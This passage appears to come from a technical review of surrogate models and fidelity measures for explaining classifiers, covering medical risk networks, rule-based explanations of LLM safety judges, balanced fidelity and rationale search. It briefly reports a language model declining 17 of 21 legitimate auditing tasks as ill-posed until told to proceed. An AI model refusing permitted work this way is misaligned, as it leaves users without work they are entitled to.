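In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang found a case where the language model was more precise. They trained a small network on simulated patients after lowering the recorded death risk of women farmers over 65, to imitate unrecorded deaths at home. GPT-6 Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six sessions in which it could run code. A script that searched every combination of conditions took less than a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and the group it reported overlapped with the true one by only 53%.

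### What access to the weights added

For the two clean neural networks in the stroke study, Liu and Yang ran extra sessions in which GPT-6 Astra could read the weights as well as query the model. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Two networks are too few to rule out a benefit, but in the earlier study, GPT-6 Astra with a tool for running code also did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. Its task was to recover a relationship that Liu and Yang had built into the simulated data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. It succeeded in all 39 sessions with the tool, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

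Without the tool, the language model had to work from the weights printed in the prompt. It succeeded in all 12 sessions on networks with 353 weights, but on networks with 3,457 weights it recovered the interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three sessions. In the failed sessions, it calculated a linear approximation of the network's behavior around one typical patient and applied it to all patients, presenting a local surrogate as a global one. Success depended on being able to calculate, and queries provided enough data for the calculations.

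The wording of the instructions also affected whether the model attempted a task. When instructed only to answer the request, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network without the tool, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. The refusals stopped after the addition of a paragraph instructing it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue. Liu and Yang used the same paragraph in the stroke study.

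### A faithful surrogate is not evidence about patients

Some people hope that surrogates will reveal medical facts that a model has learned and nobody has noticed. A faithful surrogate will also reproduce any noise the model has learned.

Liu and Yang also tested this hope. They asked GPT-6 Astra to list relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, and it produced 601 that were not on their list of established risk factors. They checked each one in patients who joined the trial after those used for training. A relationship held if a regression that adjusted for all 25 variables gave an effect in the stated direction, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. A weak but true relationship can fail this test, so some of the other 89% may be true. However, all 17 established relationships used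 as a control passed.

A simple scan of the training data for strong statistical relationships found 101, of which 28% held. That list was shorter and contained only the strongest candidates, so it is fairer to compare only relationships that also passed the test on the training data. Of these, 33% of the language model's relationships held and 30% of the scan's. Excluding duplicates, 19 of the language model's relationships held, and the scan had found 16 of them without a surrogate.

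Agreement between several models does not prove that a pattern is real either. In the simulated study, Liu and Yang trained three networks on resampled versions of the same data, and all three contained an interaction between two laboratory values that was absent from the process that simulated the patients. In a related result, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that some linear surrogates of neural networks that predict numbers had high fidelity to the network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

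### Turning a judge's decisions into rules

The stroke models take 25 numbers, so a formula can refer to their inputs directly. A text has no such list of inputs, and a surrogate that refers to single words misses much of what a modern classifier responds to. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, instead use language models to write rules about concepts. The classifiers they explain, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, are language models acting as judges, meaning they label texts according to some criterion, in this case whether a prompt is harmful.

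The method has two parts. CLoVE explains single decisions. One example is the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the judge wrongly labelled harmful. CLoVE proceeds as follows:

1. A separate language model argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
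2. LIME queries the judge to find the words that count towards each label. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another language model, the verifier, discards any concept that those words do not support.
4. The remaining concepts form an explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

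GloVE then merges many of these explanations into a set of rules. It builds a graph of the concepts, with arrows from those in each BECAUSE clause to those in the matching DESPITE clause. It groups similar concepts and uses a language model to suggest labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies a suggested label. GloVE keeps the label that covers the most concepts and merges only the concepts whose probability passes a threshold. After several rounds, it converts the remaining arrows into rules.

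A rule has the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v or w", where u, v and w are concepts. It applies only when a text contains u and at least one of the DESPITE concepts. For example, the rule "harmful if the text mentions beheading, despite a culinary context" does not cover a text that mentions beheading without a culinary context. That text would need a separate rule.

CLoVE provides only limited verification of the explanations that Gajcin and colleagues call verifiable. It never adds or removes a concept and queries the judge again, although they write that it confirms that its concepts are enough to flip the judge's decision. The only evidence from the judge is LIME's list of words, which can vary between runs, and a language model decides whether the words support the concept. Errors can also build up as GloVE merges labels into broader ones. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how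 well the final labels follow from the original concepts. This bound contains the factor tᴺ, where t is the threshold and N is the number of rounds. With t = 0.9, the factor falls to 0.59 after five rounds.

### How faithful the rules are

The table shows the share of prompts on which the rules and the judge agreed. GELPE, the method used for comparison, finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them.

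| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

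The highest scores are weak evidence of a good surrogate because they come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful requests. A single rule that labelled everything harmful would agree with any competent classifier on them. XSTest is a much better test because it mixes dangerous prompts with innocent ones that sound dangerous. GloVE agreed with LlamaGuard on only 60% of XSTest prompts. GELPE agreed on 63%, but its F1 score was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, which suggests that GELPE labelled nearly everything harmless. GloVE is therefore more informative, but neither surrogate describes LlamaGuard well on difficult prompts.

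Gajcin and colleagues also tested the rules on prompts from OpenAIMod with unrelated text pasted around them. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. They count this as robustness, which would be a virtue in a classifier but is a fault in a surrogate. If the rules and Granite Guardian were about equally accurate on the original prompts, as they were on the whole dataset, they must have disagreed on at least about a third of the altered ones. Someone who read the rules would not learn that irrelevant text can mislead Granite Guardian.

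In a user study, 18 IBM employees saw explanations from either GloVE or GELPE and predicted a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it amounts to about two answers out of 90 if the groups were of equal size. No group worked without explanations, so the study cannot show whether either method helped. Participants rated GloVE as more useful (p = 0.04), but Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand its rules. Even a person who applied the rules perfectly would match the judge on only about 60% to 74% of XSTest prompts.

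### Formulas, rules in words and programs

A 128-term formula gives the same answer for the same patient, whoever uses it. A rule in words is shorter and can express ideas such as "fictional context", but somebody has to decide whether it applies. For example, if a rule classifies texts containing violent language as harmful, one reader might apply it to "the striker murdered the defence" and another might not. The rule's fidelity may therefore change when a different person or language model applies it.

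Language models do not share a common definition of safety, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying written criteria has to pick one meaning for every ambiguous term, and must still decide borderline cases even when a term is clear.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the effect of written rules depends on the language model applying them. Its algorithm learns a rulebook in plain English, which a language model follows to classify texts. Each rule has a trigger and a list of exceptions. The rulebook is a classifier rather than a surrogate, because the algorithm learns it from the true labels. On a task about what follows from a contract,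 a rulebook raised the F1 score of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.743 to 0.790 but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.668 to 0.640. The two models did not use identical rules, since the algorithm selects rules by how well the model applies them. A cleaner test would give the same surrogate to several models and measure its fidelity with each.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to have the language model write code. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for 80 short Python programs that score answers by criteria such as logical coherence, and combined the votes of the best ones. Programs give the same result whoever runs them, but their names can mislead. The example program for logical coherence scores an answer partly by how similar its parts are in word count, though the parts of a coherent argument can differ in length. On average, the programs chose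 the preferred answer 78% of the time. This figure measures accuracy rather than fidelity, so it does not show that the programs reproduce how any particular language model judges.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used GPT-4o to compile a list of 483 safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition". A separate model marks about ten of them as present in each text by measuring similarity in meaning. A small logistic regression or set of rules then predicts from these marks how one annotator, human or machine, will label the text. All annotators' surrogates use the same marks, so differences between them reflect how the annotators weigh the concepts, not how they understand the words. The surrogates predicted language-model annotators' labels with more than 80% accuracy.

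Oesterling and colleagues assume that nothing in a text makes it safer, so they allow concepts to count only towards "unsafe". Their surrogates therefore could not represent a judge that labels a question about building a weapon unsafe but labels the same question about building one in Minecraft safe. GloVE's DESPITE clauses can express this kind of counter-evidence.

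## What a fidelity score shows about a surrogate

Many of the surrogates described so far agree with their classifier on more than 90% of inputs. How impressive that is depends on how easy it was to achieve. If a classifier outputs "no" for 95% of inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity but contains no information about what leads to a "yes".

### Fidelity and rare classes

Suppose a fraud detector flags 50 of 1,000 payments. Surrogate A flags nothing, so it disagrees with the detector on those 50. Surrogate B flags 40 of the 50 and another 40 that the detector lets through, so it also disagrees on 10 + 40 = 50 payments. Both have a fidelity of 95%, but only B could help someone understand what the detector flags.

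One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, a method that *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes in its review of ways to evaluate explanations. The average over the classes is called balanced fidelity. Surrogate A matches the detector on none of the flagged payments and all the others, so its balanced fidelity is 50%. Surrogate B matches it on 80% of the flagged payments and 95.8% of the others, so its balanced fidelity is 88%.

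*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) used balanced fidelity to evaluate surrogates that imitate an image classifier's decision about a single class, such as whether a picture shows a school bus. The classifier labelled only 56 of more than 4,000 test images as school buses, so a surrogate that always answered "no" would have had an ordinary fidelity of over 98% but a balanced fidelity of 50%. The actual surrogates had an average balanced fidelity of about 99% on the three main classes.

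However, most of the other images looked nothing like a school bus. When Tredowicz and colleagues compared each class only with the five classes that the classifier represents most similarly, balanced fidelity fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles. The surrogate still agreed with the classifier on nearly all the beagles, so 67% means it accepted about two thirds of the similar images the classifier rejected. Balanced fidelity corrects for unequal class sizes, but it still depends on how hard the inputs in each class are.

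### Target-Model Skill

Burger takes a different approach and compares the surrogate with an explicit alternative. The measure is

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here D(g, f) is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the surrogate g and the classifier f on a stated set of inputs, and r is a reference predictor that the surrogate ought to beat. The skill is 1 if the surrogate matches the classifier exactly, 0 if it does no better than the reference, and negative if it does worse. If the reference always returns the mean of the classifier's outputs on those inputs, the skill equals R².

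A natural reference for the fraud detector is a model that never flags a payment. It disagrees with the detector on 5% of payments, so a surrogate with 98% fidelity has a skill of 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Surrogates A and B both have a skill of 0, because the formula counts every disagreement equally. Balanced fidelity is therefore better for someone who cares mainly about the rare class.

Burger used the measure to test how much a score depends on the inputs. The data formed two interlocking half-moons, and a small neural network learned to tell them apart. Burger chose 50 points where the network's probability was close to 0.5, sampled inputs around each one, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels. The reference for each point was the network's average probability over the inputs used for fitting. The table shows the results on new inputs by distance from the point the surrogate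 was meant to explain.

| Distance | Share of inputs | Mean squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 overstates how well the surrogates worked near the points they were meant to explain. There, they did only a little better than a constant prediction, and at the points themselves their probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. The overall score is correct, but it mostly measures performance on inputs far from those points. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

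The example is unfavourable to local surrogates. Every point lay on a curved boundary, and the samples spread over most of the dataset, so a narrower spread would probably have produced a better fit. Still, reporting fidelity near the explained input as well as over the whole neighbourhood takes little extra work.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Two models can give the same answer but depend on different parts of the input. Suppose a passage about a bridge includes the sentence "Drivers pay a toll", and the question is whether driving across costs money. Two language models each answer "true" with log-odds of 4. Deleting the sentence lowers the first model's log-odds to −1 but the second model's only to 3.5, perhaps because the second model's training data mentioned the toll. Anyone who used the first model to explain the second would wrongly conclude that the second model's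 answer depended on that sentence.

Chlenski and colleagues measured this with two scores. If ℓ is a model's log-odds for a prompt, and Δℓ is the change in its log-odds when one sentence is missing, then for a surrogate S and a target T

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)
attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

where r² is the squared correlation. This is more lenient than R² because it ignores differences in scale. If one model's log-odds were always twice the other's, r² would be 1.

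The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Chlenski and colleagues made 27,516 deletions across 3,270 questions, including deletions of instruction sentences and of the question itself. The medians given earlier, 0.718 for prediction fidelity and 0.451 for attribution fidelity, are for the 55 pairs formed by eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair, even for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, which scored 0.826 for attribution and 0.956 for prediction. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity was only 0.168.

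Random noise does not explain these low scores, since repeated runs showed that noise alone would still allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the agreement is also uninformative, because deleting the question tends to weaken any model's answer. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers, and the median score was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the shuffle reduced the score from 0.404 to 0.017, which suggests that the models do agree to some extent about which evidence matters.

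It is harder to say whether they agree less about the evidence than about the answers. Prediction fidelity can be high just because both models usually answer correctly. Suppose two models answer eight questions, with these log-odds:

| Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 5, 3 |
| False | −5, −5, −3, −3 | −5, −3, −5, −3 |

Over all eight questions, r² is 0.89, but it is 0 among the four whose answer is "true" and 0 among the other four. The models agree on which statements are true, but not on which answers have higher confidence. The correct answer does not raise r² for deletion effects in this way, because each effect is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, and anything the correct answer adds to both cancels out.

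Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed. These are medians over the 55 pairs:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

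Holding the answer fixed removes most of the gap, and considering only questions that both models got right reverses it. The reversal partly results from this selection. When both models are right and the answer is "true", all the log-odds are positive, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrower range. The two scores are not really on a common scale, so neither ordering establishes a general fact about language models. But an attribution fidelity of 0.451 is low regardless, because one model's deletion effects account for less than half of the variation in another's.

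Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Pairs of models with high prediction fidelity nearly always had high attribution fidelity too, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.94. Similar internal workings were a much poorer guide. Attention weights, which determine how heavily a model weights each part of the text, were very similar across models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects, or about 20% if the direction of the effects is ignored.

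Other tests gave broadly similar results. Across seven settings, including harder reasoning and reading questions, prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons between pairs of models. When Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the instructions instead of deleting sentences, prediction fidelity averaged 0.480, but the r² between the changes that the rewriting caused in two models was only 0.092.

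Fidelity also varied between prompts, and a user could predict how. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which passage sentence had the largest effect on GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Some of the cases in the top third were easy, since choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question worked 63% of the time there. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its guesses about GPT-4o were reliable.

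### What a faithful surrogate leaves out

A surrogate can also have high fidelity but lack what makes the original model worth using. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. The network's R² against the real costs was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula trained directly on the costs. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, measured as R² against the network's outputs, but its R² against the real costs was only 0.67.

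No linear surrogate could have kept the network's advantage. The directly trained formula is already about as good as a linear formula can be, so the network's extra 0.09 must come from non-linear patterns. Those patterns are in the 8% of the network's variance that the surrogate left out, so even with a fidelity of 0.92, the surrogate lacks what made the network better.

The surrogate's drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear formulas were the best possible fits on the same data, the difference between them would be a linear pattern in the network's errors. Correcting that pattern would raise the network's R² by 0.11 to 0.98, which seems far too high for medical costs, which are hard to predict. The surrogate was probably not the best linear fit to the network on the test data, and a better one might have scored close to 0.78.

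Eshbaugh's other main experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on areas with incomes in the middle 80%, then tested them on richer and poorer areas. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest areas, but fell to 0.29 in the poorest. In the middle areas, the surrogate's typical error was much larger than the network's (0.72 compared with 0.52), but in the richest areas it was smaller (0.84 compared with 0.93). The fidelity score therefore could not be used to detect that the network had become the worse predictor in the richest areas.

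### Equally faithful surrogates with different reasons

When two features nearly always change together, a surrogate can use either one. The radius and perimeter of the cell nuclei mentioned earlier have a correlation of 0.998. Let r and p be the two measurements, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose a classifier's log-odds are r + p. A surrogate of the form (1 + c)r + (1 − c)p differs from the classifier by c(r − p). If ρ is the correlation between r and p, then

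R² = 1 − c²(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The table shows R² for four surrogates, first on real nuclei and then on artificial ones whose radius and perimeter vary independently.

| Surrogate | Apparent reason | R², real nuclei | R², independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | Only radius matters | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2p | Only perimeter matters | 0.999 | 0 |
| 3r − p | A larger perimeter lowers the risk | 0.996 | −3 |
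| 3p − r | A larger radius lowers the risk | 0.996 | −3 |

On real nuclei, the first two surrogates are equally faithful, although they use different features. The last two differ from each other in the direction of both effects, yet are almost as faithful. Only nuclei whose radius and perimeter do not match would distinguish the four, and the classifier has probably never been given any. The choice of surrogate hardly matters for predicting the classifier's output for real patients, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether the classifier uses perimeter at all.

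Burger found a milder version of this in census data. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest, using five sets of samples drawn from similar people. In three of the sets, shuffling had broken some of the links between features. The average squared error on real records was between 0.0064 and 0.0066 for all five sets, but shuffling changed which feature had the largest coefficient for 16% to 20% of people. Redrawing the sample without shuffling changed it for 8%, so some of these changes are random variation like that between runs of LIME.

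The same problem affects attempts to rank a model's features by importance. When features are correlated, retraining a model from a different random start can reverse their order of importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete (without ties) all at once. A ranking that stays the same when the order of importance changes must either contain ties or be wrong about some of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability under retraining.

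Researchers call a group of models that perform similarly but may work differently a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a good explanation should reveal these differences, and criticise tests that reward the same explanation for every model in the set. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), equally accurate surrogates of one physical system can also give conflicting physical explanations.

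Some evidence suggests that such conflicts are not typical. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared several surrogates of a simulation and found that the more closely two of them agreed in their predictions, the more similar their SHAP values were. If several types of surrogate agree on both predictions and SHAP values, they probably have not all picked up the same artefact. This is a sensible check, but it may work better for simulations, where researchers can vary each input independently, than for hospital or court records, where they cannot.

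Bordt, Finck and colleagues warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that an owner who has to explain a classifier could present the most flattering of several equally faithful surrogates.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should use interpretable models instead of justifying black boxes with surrogates in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, while any other surrogate disagrees with it on some inputs. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees on a tenth of inputs, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no good reason to trust it on the rest.

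Even a surrogate whose predictions nearly always match the black box's may use different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could match such a model well with a rule that predicts arrest for Black people. A judge or defendant who read that rule would misunderstand how the model works. Rudin thinks that ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism does not apply to ProPublica's finding about people who did not reoffend, because that finding compares the scores with real outcomes and needs no surrogate. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

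Replacing black boxes is only attractive if interpretable models predict well. Rudin argues that they usually do when the data consist of meaningful features, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. On data from Broward County in Florida, the CORELS algorithm produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
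- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms would contain at least one.

Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build, and that companies earn money by keeping models secret. One proposed remedy is to ban the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

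The argument about accuracy is convincing for tables with a few meaningful columns, like the Broward County data, but less so for text, where someone has to construct such columns first.

The argument from 90% fidelity is weaker when users can submit any case to both models and check whether the surrogate's output matches the black box's. But two models can agree on a case for different reasons, so Rudin's point about race still holds. The trees that Vidal and Ferry describe match an ensemble on every input, so they are an exception to the claim that explanations must be wrong. They also illustrate Rudin's dilemma, because anyone with a readable exact copy of the ensemble might as well use the copy instead.

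### Examining a model that somebody else built

Rudin's advice is useful to people who can choose their model. A rejected loan applicant, a journalist or a regulator usually has to deal with a model that an organisation already uses, and cannot replace it with a three-rule list.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed a method, *Distill-and-Compare*, for outsiders in this position. They train one transparent model to imitate the black box's risk scores and another to predict what actually happened, then look at where the two differ. For example, if the first model adds much more risk for being young than the second does, the black box may be overstating the risk that young people pose. The method works with a file of past scores and outcomes, so it does not require query access. They applied it to COMPAS, police stops, Chicago police data and loans from Lending Club.

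They also devised a statistical test for whether a dataset lacks important features that the black box uses. The test suggested that ProPublica's COMPAS data probably lack such features. This supports Rudin's warning, since a surrogate may attribute the effects of missing features to the ones it has. But it also shows that an outsider can sometimes detect the problem. An outsider who can query the black box can do more, as in the stroke audit, where GPT-6 Astra found 23 of 24 planted flaws.

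A philosophical reply to Rudin is that science often relies on simplifications that are not strictly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can still give real understanding if researchers state their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. This defence applies to scientists learning about nature from a model they can inspect. It explicitly excludes proprietary systems, so it offers little help to someone investigating COMPAS.

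In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose treating a surrogate like a scientific theory, without claiming that the black box follows the surrogate's rules. The surrogate must match every recorded output of the black box, and its developers must revise it whenever a new output contradicts it and document each change for auditors. Fidelity on the recorded outputs is therefore always 100% and uninformative. How often new outputs force a revision would be a better measure of the surrogate's quality.

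Bordt and colleagues are more sceptical about explanations when the model's owner and the recipient have opposing interests, as a bank and a rejected applicant do. They recommend testing the model's decisions directly instead of the owner's explanations, and argue that whether a black box is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine it. They agree with Rudin that an interpretable or otherwise constrained model is the only solution if society is unwilling to leave the owner any discretion.

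Their objection is weaker against a surrogate the outsider builds, because the outsider chooses the inputs and can use the surrogate to decide which decisions to test. Suppose an auditor's surrogate of a lending model gives a large negative weight to being over 60. The auditor can resubmit real applications with only the age changed. If the decisions change, the model uses age. If they stay the same, the surrogate was probably using age as a stand-in for something correlated with it, such as retirement income, and the auditor can test that next.

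## Finding a rationale for a classifier that is already trained

Someone who wants to know why a classifier gave a text its label can look for a short selection of the text's words that is enough by itself to produce that label. They may not need a surrogate.

### The search problem

Let x be a text of n words, let f(x) be the classifier's score for a class, and let x_S be the same text with every word outside the set S masked. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest set S that satisfies

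f(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold, such as a score of 0.85. They call the result a sufficient input subset. It resembles an anchor, but an anchor has to preserve the label while the other words vary at random, whereas here the other words are all missing at once.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, which is about 10²³³ for the 774 tokens of an average film review in ERASER. Searching the smallest subsets first helps only if the rationale is very short, since a 200-word review has 2.5 billion subsets of five words. Most trained models do not satisfy the assumptions that would make the search easier, such as convexity, so practical methods look for a good rationale instead of the best one.

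### Backward search on a six-word review

Carter and colleagues work backwards from the full text:

1. Mask the word whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored words are a rationale.
3. Mask that rationale in the original text and repeat both steps on the other words. Stop when those words score below τ.

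Suppose the review is "Superb acting, not boring, slightly long", and the score is the log-odds that the review is positive. With every word masked, the log-odds are 0. "Superb" adds 2.5, "acting" adds 0.1, "slightly" adds nothing and "long" subtracts 0.4. "Not" and "boring" together add 2.2, but "boring" without "not" subtracts 2.0, and "not" without "boring" subtracts 0.5. The full review scores 4.4. Let τ be 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

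| Word masked | Words left | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | superb acting not boring slightly long | 4.4 |
| long | superb acting not boring slightly | 4.8 |
| slightly | superb acting not boring | 4.8 |
| acting | superb not boring | 4.7 |
| superb | not boring | 2.2 |
| boring | not | −0.5 |
| not | (none) | 0 |

From the bottom of the table up, "not" scores −0.5 and "not boring" scores 2.2, so "not boring" is a rationale. With those two words masked, the rest of the review still scores 2.2, so the search runs again and finds "superb", which scores 2.5 alone. The remaining words, "acting", "slightly" and "long", score −0.3, so the search stops.

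The review therefore has two valid rationales with no words in common. A reader who saw only "not boring" might expect the label to change if those words were removed, but "superb" would keep it positive. The search can also miss the smallest rationale at first. Here it masked "superb" early because "not boring" scored slightly higher than "superb not" (2.2 compared with 2.0).

Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single word from a rationale brings its score below τ, and that masking all the rationales together brings the text's score below τ. They prove that a rationale is the smallest possible only for certain simple classifiers, such as linear ones. Because the rationales cannot share words, the method can miss some. If "good" with "cast" and "good" with "story" were each enough to reach τ, it would return only one of the pairs.

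Step 1 continues until every word is masked because a score can fall below τ and then rise above it again. On an image of a handwritten 9, stopping the first time the score fell below τ would have given a larger set of pixels than necessary. The method returns nothing when even a fully masked text scores above τ, since no particular words can then be responsible for the decision.

Masking a word means replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with the average embedding of the vocabulary. Carter and colleagues found that deleting the word changed predictions more than masking it did. However, someone who can submit only text to the classifier cannot mask words this way, so they would have to delete words or replace them with random ones.

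In the main test on text, a neural network scored beer reviews for aroma. The median rationale found by backward search contained 3.9% of the review, and most reviews had one or two rationales. Carter and colleagues also built rationales by adding words in the order of LIME's scores until they reached the same threshold. The median for these was 7.2%, and the longest took up 84% of its review, compared with 17% for backward search. The difference is partly because backward search optimises what the comparison measures.

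Sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma were often not enough for the network. Its score for one review fell from 0.93 to 0.62 when it received only those sentences. The rationales also differed between two networks with similar accuracy. One network's rationales were usually not enough for the other, and one of the two often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which may not refer to aroma.

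### Confident predictions from nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a similar search and got rationales that made no sense. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It estimates importance from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's embedding. It also tries several orders of removal in parallel to find the shortest rationales.

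One model answered questions about a passage that said John Jacob Astor had invested in a lighting system but Tesla had spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Across three tasks, the remnants averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 examples per task, either in full or reduced, that the models had answered correctly. The table shows how often people were right, or their F1 score for passages. The last column is for remnants from models that had extra training, described below.

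| Task | Full input | Reduced | Reduced, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| Two sentences, one implies the other | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| Two sentences, contradictory | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Two sentences, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

The models still answered all of these reduced examples correctly, because the method never changes a prediction. People did much worse on most of them. When they had to choose between a reduced example and a random selection of the same number of words, they split almost evenly.

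Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confidence on complete questions but never teaches it to be uncertain about fragments. Their method first removed "Broncos" from a question about where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage described two teams, so the question no longer had a definite answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

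Another explanation is that the remaining words contain real statistical cues. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentence pairs to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. A quirk of one network would probably not transfer so well. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a similar result for image classifiers, which stayed confident with 95% of an image masked. The remaining pixels looked meaningless to people, but they formed valid patterns in the benchmark and were enough for high test accuracy. A nonsensical rationale may therefore accurately reflect a shortcut the model has learned.

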